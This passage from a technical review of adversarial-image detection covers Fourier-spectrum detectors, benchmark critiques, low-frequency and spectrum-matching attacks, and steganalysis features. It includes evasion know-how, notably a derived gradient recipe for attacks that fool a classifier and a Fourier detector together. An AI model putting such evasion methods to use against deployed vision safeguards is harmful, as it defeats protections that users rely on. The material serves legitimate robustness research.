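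DeepFool was much easier to detect in deeper layers. With magnitudes from the first two layers, counting the input image as one, the detector's AUC for DeepFool was 62.1%. It was 70.2% about a third of the way through the network and 94.8% at the end. For BIM, the AUC was already 97.5% in the first two layers. DeepFool barely changes the pixels, but by the last layer the change has to be large enough to alter the label, which makes it easier to detect there.

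The table gives each version's AUC in per cent, first on CIFAR-10 and then on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For comparison, it includes the Mahalanobis detector, an earlier method that measures how far an image's internal features lie from the nearest class's average, allowing for their normal variation.

| Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image magnitudes | 99.7 / 98.4 | 97.8 / 94.1 | 97.9 / 95.1 | 60.9 / 62.2 | 56.1 / 54.8 |
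| Feature-map magnitudes | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.5 | 99.9 / 99.7 | 80.3 / 91.0 | 77.7 / 93.0 |
| Feature-map phases | 99.9 / 99.3 | 99.9 / 96.7 | 99.6 / 97.6 | 92.2 / 84.4 | 93.3 / 84.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.8 / 96.3 | 99.3 / 81.3 | 98.6 / 82.1 | 84.6 / 95.3 | 84.6 / 94.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the phases of the feature maps beat the magnitudes by 12 points for DeepFool and 16 for C&W. On CIFAR-100, the magnitudes beat the phases, and the Mahalanobis detector beat both. Harder and colleagues also changed the set-up for these two attacks on CIFAR-100, using only the last activation layer and replacing logistic regression with a support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries. When they tested groups of layers one at a time on CIFAR-10, magnitudes were slightly better than phases in most cases. Phase therefore has no general advantage, and the 92.2% and 93.3% depend on a particular choice of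 layers and data.

Frequency may also have little to do with the best results. VGG-16 repeatedly halves its grids, so by the last activation layer a 32 × 32 image has become 512 maps of only 2 × 2 values. The transform of such a map has four coefficients: the sum of the four values and three differences between them. All four are real numbers, so their phases reduce to plus or minus signs. The detector still reached an AUC of 84% for DeepFool on CIFAR-100 from those signs alone, which suggests that the evidence is mainly in the features the network computed. A defender also needs access to the classifier to use this version.

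### Training on one attack and testing on another

Because a defender rarely knows which attack to expect, Harder and colleagues trained detectors on one attack and tested them on another, using CIFAR-10. The image-only detector transferred well among the three fixed-budget attacks. Its AUC was 97.3% when trained on FGSM and tested on BIM, and 99.8% when trained on BIM and tested on FGSM. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 100% from FGSM to BIM but only 20% from BIM to FGSM, which means it usually rated FGSM images as less suspicious than natural ones. The detector that used the phases of the feature maps lost about ten points in both directions.

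Only the feature-map phases transferred well between DeepFool and C&W, with AUCs of 90.1% and 90.9%. The feature-map magnitudes fell to 33.1% when trained on C&W and tested on DeepFool, well below the 50% expected from guessing, although both attacks search for small L2 changes. The experiments tested transfer only within the two groups, so they did not test a detector trained on PGD against C&W. That problem is harder, and a defender who has trained on the standard attacks is more likely to face it.

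### Which frequencies carry the signal

Harder and colleagues also trained the image-only detector on parts of the spectrum. They divided the index values from 0 to 31 into four bands and obtained these AUCs in per cent:

| Indices | BIM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 53.8 | 50.3 |
| 8–15 | 98.0 | 60.9 |
| 16–23 | 98.5 | 62.6 |
| 24–31 | 59.0 | 50.7 |
| All | 97.8 | 61.0 |

They took the first band as the lowest quarter of the frequencies and the last as the highest, and concluded that adversarial perturbations are a mid-frequency matter. But frequency doesn't rise all the way from index 0 to index 31. Pixel values are real numbers, which makes every spectrum symmetric:

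F(N − l, N − k) has the same magnitude as F(l, k)

In the 4 × 4 example, index 3 repeated index 1, and the fastest wave was at index 2. In a 32 × 32 image, the fastest wave is at index 16, and index 31 is as slow as index 1. Because of this repetition, at most 514 of the 1,024 magnitudes in a channel are distinct. Under the paper's formula, the two outer bands hold the low frequencies and the two middle bands hold the high ones. If each band covers the same range of rows and columns, the two outer bands contain nearly the same magnitudes as each other, and so do the two middle bands, which fits the way the scores pair up.

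The band test may also have used centred spectra, in which the lowest frequency is moved to the centre, mainly for display. The paper doesn't state whether the detector used this layout, but it describes the corners of its plots as the high-frequency areas, which is true only of a centred plot. If the band test did use it, the middle bands would hold the lowest frequencies and the outer bands the highest, so the signal would be at the low end, with almost nothing at the high end. That is hard to reconcile with the plots, in which Harder and colleagues saw the clearest differences in the corners.

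The detector is more likely to rely on the upper half of the frequency range, from 8 to 16 cycles across the image, than on the middle frequencies, because the two middle bands do not correspond to the middle frequencies in either layout. The bands are too wide to show whether the bottom or the top of that half matters more. The low frequencies even seem to hurt detection slightly, since with indices 8 to 23 alone, the AUC was 98.7% for BIM and 64.2% for DeepFool, both slightly higher than with the full spectrum.

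These results are consistent with the earlier finding that perturbations are not purely high-frequency. A perturbation can have a lot of low-frequency content that a detector cannot find, because photographs vary so much at low frequencies. The band test measures where the perturbation stands out from natural variation, which may not be where it is largest.

### Detecting AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a package of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD with different losses. The third, FAB, searches for a minimal change to the image, and the fourth, Square, uses only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. In the standard mode, each attack receives only the images on which the earlier ones failed. On an undefended classifier, the first version of PGD usually succeeds, so nearly all the resulting images come from PGD. The test therefore includes very few FAB images,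 which should carry fainter traces.

*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) applied SpectralDefense to AutoAttack and left out the Fourier phases. The paper reports a detection rate of 99.3% for ImageNet, but that rate doesn't measure how many natural photographs the detector wrongly flagged.

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) used this work to criticize the field's main leaderboard, RobustBench. It ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, most often on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Lorenz and colleagues argued that this budget is unrealistically large because even a simple detector catches the attacked images, and that findings on small images do not carry over to larger ones.

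They attacked a WideResNet 28-10, the design behind most of the successful entries, but trained it without any defence. To compare attacks they multiplied two rates:

success under detection = attack success rate × detector's miss rate

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack and DeepFool both fooled the classifier every time. A random forest using the images' Fourier magnitudes detected every AutoAttack image but missed 53% of the DeepFool images. AutoAttack's success rate under detection, the share of images that fool the classifier and evade the detector, was therefore zero. DeepFool, the older attack, is far stronger by this measure.

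The measure ignores false alarms, so a detector that flagged every image would score a perfect zero. A fairer test is possible because Lorenz and colleagues also give F1 scores. F1 combines precision with the true-positive rate, and on a test set with equal numbers of adversarial and natural images it also fixes the false-positive rate:

FPR = 2 · TPR / F1 − 1 − TPR

The table shows results for AutoAttack at different budgets. It lists the share of attacks that fooled the classifier, then the share that the random forest detected and, after the slash, the share of natural images it wrongly flagged. The ImageNet images are shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

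| Budget | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: image spectrum | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: image spectrum | ImageNet: feature maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% / 8% | 100% | 89% / 34% | 99.7% / 0.3% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 99.7% / 16% | 100% | 73% / 50% | 99.7% / 4% |
| 2/255 | 94% | 90% / 28% | 100% | 54% / 41% | 96% / 8% |
| 1/255 | 56% | 74% / 38% | 99.7% | 51% / 52% | 94% / 16% |

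At the standard budget, the feature-map detector is close to perfect on ImageNet, while the image-only detector is much weaker despite its low miss rates. On ImageNet, an attacker can cut the budget to a quarter or an eighth and still fool an undefended classifier almost every time, while the image-only detector does no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 1/255 nearly halves the attacker's success rate, so the attacker has to trade success for concealment. The feature maps also gave no advantage on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, the feature-map detector missed 16% of attacks, compared with 10% for the image-only detector, at about the same false-positive rate.

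The detector also did poorly against DeepFool and C&W when Lorenz and colleagues used feature-map magnitudes from a subset of layers. On CIFAR-10, it missed 47% of DeepFool images and 41% of C&W images. Its false-positive rate for DeepFool was about 50%, so it did little better than chance on that attack. In the original experiments on VGG-16, feature-map magnitudes had given an AUC of about 80% for both attacks. The choice of layers is the most likely cause of the difference, since these attacks show clearly only near the end of the network. Even so, a defender cannot assume that the published results will hold for a new classifier.

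### Larger images

Lorenz and colleagues also shrank ImageNet and a set of celebrity portraits to 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side. On the portraits, which the classifier sorted by hair colour, the image-only random forest missed 22% of AutoAttack images at 32 pixels, 6% at 64 and none at 128. The false-positive rate also fell, from about 33% to 15%. On ImageNet, the miss rate fell from 11% to under 1%, but the detector wrongly flagged at least about a third of natural images at every size.

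One reason for the improvement may be that a fixed L∞ budget allows a larger total change in a larger image. Neighbouring pixels are also more alike at higher resolution, so natural images have less fine detail to hide the perturbation. DeepFool and C&W have no fixed budget, and the random forest's F1 scores on them mostly stayed close to 50% at every size on both datasets.

Detection performance depended on what the images showed as well as their size. On 32 × 32 pixel images attacked with AutoAttack at 8/255, the same kind of detector had an F1 score of 96% for CIFAR-10, 80% for ImageNet and 74% for the portraits.

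### Is the benchmark too easy?

These results support part of the criticism. A perturbation of 8/255 is larger than an attacker needs against an undefended ImageNet classifier, and testing a detector only on AutoAttack at that budget overstates how well it works. Testing on CIFAR-10, the usual choice, further inflates the results for the image-only version.

The case against RobustBench itself is weaker. Its leaderboard mostly ranks adversarially trained classifiers, which are much harder to fool with a budget of 1/255 than undefended ones. When *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* appeared, the best of them withstood about 66% of AutoAttack's attempts on CIFAR-10. A limit of 8/255 also includes every smaller perturbation, so a classifier that gives the right answer everywhere within that limit also withstands the fainter attacks that would slip past a detector. AutoAttack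 uses most of its budget because its objective doesn't reward concealment, so how easily a detector catches it is weak evidence of how well an attacker could hide.

Lorenz and colleagues also wrote that AutoAttack seems to push images "beyond reasonable class boundaries", even at lower budgets. Their experiments don't establish this, because a statistical test can detect a change that no person would notice. Testing the claim would require asking people whether an altered image of a cat still looks like a cat.

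### A similar detector on ImageNet

Adding more features did not solve the problem of minimal attacks. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (2021) trained a detector on the magnitudes and phases of an image's spectrum and on the image's entropy. The detector was 99% accurate against FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10, but only about 50% accurate against DeepFool and C&W on ImageNet.

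That comparison changes both the attack and the dataset, so it can't show how much each contributed to the fall. The image-only version of SpectralDefense was 59% accurate for DeepFool and 55% for C&W on CIFAR-10, so the change of attack probably accounts for much of the fall. The paper's remedy was to clean these images instead of detecting them, using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The classifier then labelled 70% of the adversarial images correctly.

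### An attacker who knows about the spectrum

None of the attacks in these experiments used knowledge of the detector. Harder and colleagues named adaptive attacks, which do use it, as an open question in their conclusion, although they knew that such attacks had broken many earlier defences. Their image-only detector has no obvious protection against them. The Fourier magnitudes change smoothly with the pixels and logistic regression is a single weighted sum, so an attacker can compute the gradient through both and add it to the attack on the classifier. A random forest has no useful gradient, but an attacker could train a logistic regression as a substitute.

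The band test also suggests a simpler way to evade the detector. The outer bands gave the detector almost no useful signal, so a perturbation confined to those frequencies would leave the useful magnitudes unchanged, much as an attack on the early principal components left the PCA detector's score unchanged. Whether such an attack succeeds depends on whether the classifier is vulnerable at those frequencies, which later attacks test by shaping their spectrum.

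## Attacks that keep the frequency spectrum natural

Frequency detectors rely on perturbations adding fine detail that a photograph lacks. *A Novel Adversarial Example Detection Method Based on Frequency Domain Reconstruction* (2024) is based on the observation that most perturbations are high-frequency signals or lie on top of an image's own high-frequency content. Its detector filters the image's spectrum, rebuilds the image and runs a consistency check. An attacker would undermine this approach if they could fool the classifier with broad, smooth changes.

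### Flat spectra and falling spectra

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on every image in a test set, subtracted each original from its attacked version, and averaged the Fourier magnitudes of the differences over the successful attacks. For a normally trained classifier, the perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so these perturbations are high-frequency only relative to photographs.

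Suppose a photograph's magnitudes are inversely proportional to frequency, falling from 160 at one cycle across the image to 10 at sixteen cycles. A perturbation with a magnitude of 1 at every frequency is 0.6% of the photograph's magnitude at one cycle and 10% at sixteen. A detector would find it much more easily at high frequencies, although the perturbation is no stronger there.

The more recent *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) seems to disagree. It proposes a method for cleaning perturbations out of images and reports that perturbations are mainly concentrated at high frequencies. In its plots, the spectra of clean and attacked images match at low and middle frequencies and diverge at high ones. A perturbation spread evenly across frequencies would produce the same pattern, because it would be large relative to the photograph only at high frequencies.

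Huang and colleagues also plotted the perturbations on their own and again found them concentrated at high frequencies. This may be partly because most coefficients are high-frequency. In a 32 × 32 spectrum, only 225 of the 1,024 coefficients have fewer than eight cycles in both directions, so a perturbation with its energy spread evenly across the spectrum has 78% of it in the other 799. If a plot shows the total energy at each frequency, the curve for such a perturbation will rise towards the high end, but if it shows the average, the curve will be flat. The result also depends on the attack, since Huang and colleagues found that the spectra of common attacks differ significantly.

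Other studies measure adversarial changes relative to the natural image. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) expresses each change in magnitude as a percentage of the original magnitude, because natural magnitudes fall steeply as frequency rises. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) plots the logarithm of the ratio between adversarial and natural magnitudes and finds the largest differences at high frequencies. Relative measures are the right ones for judging a detector, but they don't show which frequencies an attacker has to use.

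### The classifier's effect on the perturbation

Gradient attacks change an image in the directions to which the classifier is most sensitive, so the perturbation's frequency spectrum depends partly on the classifier. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measured this sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the classifier's gradient with respect to the image. It found that the frequencies to which a classifier is most sensitive depend on the dataset, the training method and the network's architecture.

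When Yin and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained classifier, the perturbations moved towards low frequencies and their spectrum resembled that of natural images. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) reports a similar shift on ImageNet when perturbations are generated with an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one. The paper's attack on face recognition uses such a network.

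Another experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests why this happens. They added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, with an L2 norm of 4, more than twice that of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255. The normally trained classifier made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the classifier much more robust at higher frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest ones. An attacker therefore gains more from low-frequency changes when the classifier is adversarially trained. This may weaken the signal that a frequency detector relies on, even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

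Chen and colleagues tested which frequencies make ordinary attacks work. They passed natural and adversarial images through a filter that kept only the low frequencies, then gradually let more through. When only the lowest frequencies remained, normally trained convolutional networks classified both kinds of image with almost the same accuracy. As the filter let more through, accuracy on adversarial images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, while accuracy on natural images kept rising. The attack therefore worked mainly through the middle and high frequencies.

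Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, gave different results, with a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points already present at low frequencies. Chen and colleagues also swapped frequency bands between natural and adversarial images. The middle and high bands caused most of the errors in an ordinary network, while the low and middle bands caused most of them in an adversarially trained one.

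Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can make convolutional networks less vulnerable, but their attacks did not account for the filter. Yin and colleagues had already argued that an attacker who searched for errors at low frequencies would find them easily, and that JPEG compression and similar filters should therefore fail against a determined attacker.

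Recent results for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, support that argument. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted PGD to one part of the spectrum at a time and tested it on 400 samples, with a budget of 8/255. The attack succeeded 79% of the time using only low frequencies and 82% using only high ones.

### Searching among the lowest cosine coefficients

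Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, built attacks that use only low frequencies. They relied on the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG also uses. Like the Fourier transform, it describes an image as a sum of waves, but every coefficient is a real number with no separate phase. For an image with d pixels a side, the wave with index j takes the value

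cos( π(i + ½)j / d )

at pixel i, so it completes j/2 cycles across the image. The lowest frequencies are in the top-left corner of the table of coefficients. Guo and colleagues keep a corner of rd × rd coefficients, where r is a fraction such as 1/8, and set the rest to zero.

When the attacker has the classifier's gradient, each step works as follows:

1. Put the current low-frequency coefficients in the corner, with zeros elsewhere.
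2. Apply the inverse transform to get a perturbation δ in pixels, and add it to the image.
3. Compute the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to the pixels.
4. Apply the DCT to this gradient, discard everything outside the corner, and use the rest to update the coefficients.

The fourth step applies the chain rule. The inverse transform is linear and preserves lengths, so the DCT converts a gradient over pixels into a gradient over coefficients. Suppose an image is one row of four pixels and the gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1). Keeping only the two lowest coefficients turns it into (0.50, 0.21, −0.21, −0.50), a smooth slope. Only 15% of the gradient's energy remains, so the attacker may need a larger change to get the same effect.

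Guo and colleagues restricted the C&W attack in this way on ResNet-50, a convolutional network for ImageNet, and measured how much the attack changed the images. The table gives their average squared error as a typical change per pixel value, in grey levels out of 255.

| Fraction kept per side (r) | Coefficients the attacker can set | Success | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no restriction) | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 |
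| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56% | 3.2 |

With r = 1/8, the perturbation has fewer than 14 cycles across the image in each direction, but the attack still always succeeds. The typical change is about 60% larger, but Guo and colleagues still judged it imperceptible. This result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that low frequencies had little effect on convolutional networks, because Chen and colleagues filtered attacks that were free to use the whole spectrum, while Guo and colleagues made the attack find a low-frequency solution.

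Restricting changes to low frequencies also helps attackers who have no access to the gradient. The boundary attack needs only the classifier's labels. It starts from random noise that the classifier mislabels and moves towards the target photograph in random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. Drawing those steps only from low frequencies reduced the median number of queries to the classifier from 4,020 to 1,128. The same restriction reduced the median from 22,389 to 12,444 for a targeted attack that estimates the gradient from the loss at random nearby points. Guo and colleagues suggest that successful directions are more common among low-frequency changes, so random guesses succeed more often.

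The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against classifiers protected by JPEG compression or by reducing each pixel value to three bits. The low-frequency version reached an average squared error of about 0.001 after 30,000 queries, which is a typical change of eight grey levels. It required no information about which protection was in place.

### Low frequencies or just fewer choices?

A smaller search could be easier whatever frequencies it used. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this by keeping equal numbers of low, middle, high or randomly chosen DCT coefficients. They attacked ImageNet classifiers with an iterative gradient method, using 1,000 test images and a budget of 16/255 for attacks that accepted any wrong label. They masked the perturbation both during the search and afterwards:

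δ′ = IDCT( mask · DCT(δ) )

Low frequencies worked better than the other choices of frequencies in every setting, so searching a smaller space does not fully explain the advantage. The low-frequency attack did worse than an unrestricted one against a normally trained network, but it often did better against adversarially trained networks when the attacker could take only one step or had to force a particular label. When any wrong label was allowed, ten steps were enough for the unrestricted attack to catch up.

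The best defences from a 2017 competition at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, added a preprocessor to an adversarially trained network. Sharma and colleagues designed low-frequency attacks against the network alone, then tested them on the complete defences. These attacks worked much better than unrestricted ones, and the winning entry's trained denoiser gave no extra protection against them. The defended networks were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended ones, which suggests that much of their apparent robustness depended on attackers using high frequencies.

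### The cost in success and visibility

Low-frequency attacks lose more of their effectiveness on small images. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. The classifier mislabelled 12.9% of images without any attack.

| DCT coefficients kept per side | Images misclassified |
|---|---|
| 32 (no restriction) | 54.6% |
| 24 | 48.1% |
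| 16 | 46.4% |
| 8 | 37.0% |
| 4 | 26.5% |

Sixteen coefficients a side correspond to at most 7.5 cycles across the image. The image-only version of SpectralDefense probably gets most of its signal from frequencies of 8 to 16 cycles. This suggests that an attacker could avoid almost all of that range, but their success rate against this classifier would fall by about eight percentage points.

A detector trained on low-frequency attacks might still catch them, because putting the same energy into a quarter of the coefficients doubles their typical magnitude. But natural images vary most at low frequencies, which makes detection harder.

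A more obvious drawback is that low-frequency perturbations can be easier to see. At a perturbation size of 16/255, Sharma and colleagues could see them on ImageNet photographs when they kept 128 or fewer of the 299 coefficients per side, but could not see perturbations with no frequency restriction. The visible changes did not alter what the pictures seemed to show. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which studies single perturbations that fool a classifier on many images, also found that low-frequency changes generally caused colour artefacts, while middle- and high-frequency changes produced textures that were harder to see.

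The visibility of the changes depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Guo and colleagues' C&W perturbations were invisible because they typically altered each value by only about two grey levels, whereas Sharma and colleagues allowed up to sixteen. A low-frequency attack can therefore be hard to see on an undefended classifier, but against a more robust one an attacker may need changes that people notice. Sharma and colleagues argued that an L∞ limit is a poor measure of visibility, since one limit allowed both visible and invisible changes.

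### Matching the image's own spectrum

Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP), from Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda, fits the perturbation to the spectrum of the image under attack. A perturbation confined to low frequencies, by contrast, adds nothing at high frequencies, so its spectrum differs from a photograph's. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), IFAP generates a perturbation from the classifier's gradients, applies the DCT, and reshapes the coefficients to follow an envelope taken from the image's spectrum. The perturbation is therefore mostly smooth in a smooth image and can contain more fine detail in a picture of gravel.

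Yoshida and Okuda also introduced a score called Frequency Cosine Similarity for how closely the two spectra match in shape. Ordinary cosine similarity between two lists of numbers a and b is

(a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

If an image has magnitudes of 8, 4, 2 and 1 in four frequency bands, a flat perturbation of 1, 1, 1 and 1 scores 0.81. A perturbation of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 1, the maximum, because each value is a tenth of the image's magnitude in that band.

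The Fourier transform is linear, so F(x + δ) = F(x) + F(δ). If the perturbation's magnitude is at most a fraction c of the image's at every frequency, the altered image satisfies

(1 − c) · |F(x)| ≤ |F(x + δ)| ≤ (1 + c) · |F(x)|

With c = 0.05, no magnitude changes by more than 5%, and no frequency band stands out. A detector that looks for an excess at high frequencies would find little.

Yoshida and Okuda tested IFAP on images of house numbers, general objects, and textures such as terrain and fabric. Doshisha University reports that the perturbations looked more natural than those of existing methods, fooled a wide range of networks, and survived JPEG compression and blurring better. The university's account gives no success rates or measurements of visibility. It also describes no test against a trained Fourier detector, so the evidence that IFAP would evade one is indirect.

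Matching the spectrum more closely probably weakens the attack, because it leaves less of the perturbation budget for the frequencies where the classifier is most vulnerable. A perturbation strictly proportional to the image's spectrum would put most of its budget into overall brightness and the lowest frequencies, where ordinary classifiers are least sensitive.

### The gradient of a Fourier magnitude

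An attacker who knows the detector's weights doesn't have to guess which spectrum will look natural, because the detector's score has a gradient that the attacker can calculate. Take one coefficient F(l, k) = a + bi of an N × N image X, and for the pixel in row m and column n let θ = 2π(lm + kn)/N. The transform's definition gives

a = Σₘ Σₙ X(m, n) · cos θ and b = −Σₘ Σₙ X(m, n) · sin θ

Both are weighted sums of the pixels. If one pixel rises by a small amount, a changes by cos θ times that amount and b by −sin θ times it. The magnitude is M = √(a² + b²), so the chain rule gives

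∂M/∂X(m, n) = (a cos θ − b sin θ) / M

With φ as the coefficient's phase, a = M cos φ and b = M sin φ. Substituting these and using the formula for the cosine of a sum gives

∂M/∂X(m, n) = cos(θ + φ)

This holds wherever M is above zero. The derivative is a wave with the coefficient's frequency, lined up with the wave already in the image, so brightening a pixel strengthens that wave if the pixel is on a crest and weakens it if the pixel is in a trough.

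We can check this on the earlier 4 × 4 image, where each row is 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. Its coefficient F(0, 1) has a magnitude of 2 and a phase of about −37°, so the derivative for a pixel in the first column is cos(−37°), or 0.8. Raising one such pixel by 0.01 should therefore increase the magnitude by 0.008. Calculating the new magnitude directly gives √(1.61² + 1.2²) = 2.008, which matches the prediction.

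Let s be the weighted sum of magnitudes in the image-only detector from Harder and colleagues. Within each colour channel, its gradient is

∂s/∂X(m, n) = Σₗ Σₖ w(l, k) · cos(θ + φ(l, k))

A single inverse Fourier transform computes this for every pixel at once. The attacker can then raise the classifier's loss J and lower the detector's score together, for example with steps of

x′ = x + α · sign(∇J − λ∇s)

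Here λ sets how much weight the detector gets. Lowering s works better than lowering the detector's final probability, because that probability is almost flat near 1 and gives a very small gradient.

A literature search found no published adaptive attack on a Fourier detector of adversarial images with measured results. The derivation proves that the attacker has a usable gradient, but it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed or how much distortion it would need. Evading the detector may leave less room for fooling the classifier, because the attacker has to do both within the same limit on distortion. The attacker also needs the detector's weights or a good substitute.

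Results from a related task suggest that this knowledge matters. *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) attacked detectors that tell AI-generated images from real ones. Adversarial images made with PGD on one network, with a budget of 8/255, fooled another convolutional network 78% of the time but two frequency-based detectors only 26% and 48% of the time. The attacker had not used the frequency detectors' gradients, so these figures don't measure how well those detectors would withstand an adaptive attack.

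The version of SpectralDefense that uses the classifier's feature maps has similar gradients, which the attacker can pass back through the network to the pixels. For phases, the same algebra gives

∂φ/∂X(m, n) = −sin(θ + φ) / M

where X is now a feature map. This fails on the 2 × 2 maps in the last activation layer, where the phases are only signs and the gradient is zero until a sign flips. An attacker would have to work on the coefficients themselves or use a smooth substitute.

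*Feature adversaries* are small perturbations that make an image's internal features resemble those of a clean image from another class. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends them for evading a classifier and a detector together, because any statistic computed from the features, including Fourier magnitudes and phases, then matches that of a clean image. However, SpectralDefense also uses features from early layers, which stay close to the pixels, and a small perturbation may not be able to make these match those of another image.

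## Steganalysis: detecting broken relations between neighbouring pixels

A perturbation that keeps an image's frequency spectrum natural can still disturb the relations between neighbouring pixels. Steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages, has tools for measuring that disturbance. *A Comprehensive Survey of Digital Image Steganography and Steganalysis* describes two decades of competition between steganalysis and steganography, the hiding of messages, so the tools had matured long before anyone needed them for adversarial images.

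Liu, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) that steganalysis tools should also work on adversarial images. They took the idea from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had compared adversarial examples to "accidental steganography".

Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, proposed combining steganalysis with adversarial training. An adversarially trained classifier copes well with small perturbations, so the attacker has to make larger ones, which a detector can find more easily. They tested this only on MNIST digits and with a very simple detector. They also noted that the analogy with steganography is limited, because a hidden message always comes from an artificial process, whereas a perfect adversarial example would be statistically identical to a natural image and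 so undetectable.

### Pixel differences in eight directions

One of the two methods that Liu and colleagues borrowed is SPAM, short for subtractive pixel adjacency matrix, which dates from 2010. It starts with the differences between adjacent pixels. From left to right, they are

A(i, j) = X(i, j) − X(i, j + 1)

where X(i, j) is the pixel in row i and column j. Adjacent pixels usually have similar values, so the subtraction removes most of the picture and leaves mainly fine detail and noise. SPAM repeats this in eight directions: left, right, up, down and along the four diagonals.

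It then measures how often each difference follows the two before it:

M(x, y, z) = the probability that A(i, j + 2) = x, given that A(i, j + 1) = y and A(i, j) = z

These probabilities form a Markov transition table, which describes a sequence in which the next value depends only on the last few. SPAM keeps only the entries in which all three differences lie between −3 and 3, so each difference has seven possible values and each table has 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 entries. It averages the four horizontal and vertical tables into one and the four diagonal tables into another, which gives 2 × 343 = 686 numbers for an image.

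Suppose a row of pixels has the values 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104. Subtracting each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it gives four differences of −1, so in the left-to-right table a −1 always follows two other −1s. An attacker then adds 1 to the first pixel, subtracts 1 from the second, and continues alternating. The row becomes 101, 100, 103, 102, 105, and the differences become 1, −3, 1, −3. The entry for a −1 after two −1s falls to zero, and new entries appear for a 1 after the pair (1, −3) and a −3 after the pair (−3, 1). These sharp reversals are rare in smooth parts of a photograph.

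Changing one pixel has a similar effect. If the attacker raises the middle pixel to 103, the differences become −1, −2, 0, −1. The difference before the altered pixel falls by one, and the difference after it rises by one. Many unrelated changes therefore shift consecutive differences in opposite directions all over the image.

If the attacker raises all five pixels by 1, the differences between neighbours stay the same. SPAM responds only when neighbouring pixels change by different amounts, so it should respond less to the smooth, low-frequency attacks that Guo and colleagues built. Liu and colleagues did not test such attacks.

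### The Spatial Rich Model

The other method, the Spatial Rich Model (SRM), extends SPAM by using 45 predictors to estimate each pixel from its neighbours. For each predictor, it computes a residual, the predicted value minus the actual one. SPAM's difference corresponds to the simplest case, in which the prediction is the value of the next pixel. According to Chaumont (2019), in *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018*, for almost ten years rich models were the main way to detect hidden messages.

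A better predictor leaves less of the picture in the residuals. Suppose each pixel is predicted as the average of the pixels to its left and right. In the row from 100 to 104, this predicts the three inner pixels exactly, so their residuals are all 0. After the alternating noise is added, the residuals are 2, −2 and 2, which come entirely from the noise because the prediction cancels the slope in brightness.

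Other predictors take the smallest or largest of up to five residuals, which helps at the edges of objects. At a vertical edge, the pixel to the right may belong to another object and give a residual of 40, while the pixel below belongs to the same object and gives a residual of 1. The minimum is 1, so the edge does not affect the result.

SRM then rounds the residuals to a few levels and counts how often each sequence of four neighbouring rounded values occurs, horizontally and vertically. With five levels, for example, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences. Repeating the count for all the predictors and for coarser and finer rounding gives 34,671 numbers per image, about fifty times as many as SPAM.

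That is more numbers than Liu and colleagues had training images, so a single classifier could easily have learned accidental patterns. They instead used an ensemble of Fisher linear discriminants. Each discriminant takes a random subset of the numbers and finds the weighted sum that best separates natural from adversarial images. The ensemble then combines the discriminants' decisions.

### Weighting the pixels an attack is likely to change

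Hidden-message detectors can improve if they give more weight to the places where a sender probably made changes. Liu and colleagues adapted this idea by estimating a "modification probability" for every pixel. For FGSM and BIM, they pick 100 classes at random and compute the gradient of the classifier's loss for each class as a target. They scale the absolute gradients to between 0 and 1 and average them:

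P(i, j) = (1/100) · Σ scaled |∇J(X, y)| at pixel (i, j), summed over the 100 target classes y

They run the C&W attack towards each of the 100 classes and average the sizes of the resulting changes. They run DeepFool only once because it can't aim for a chosen class.

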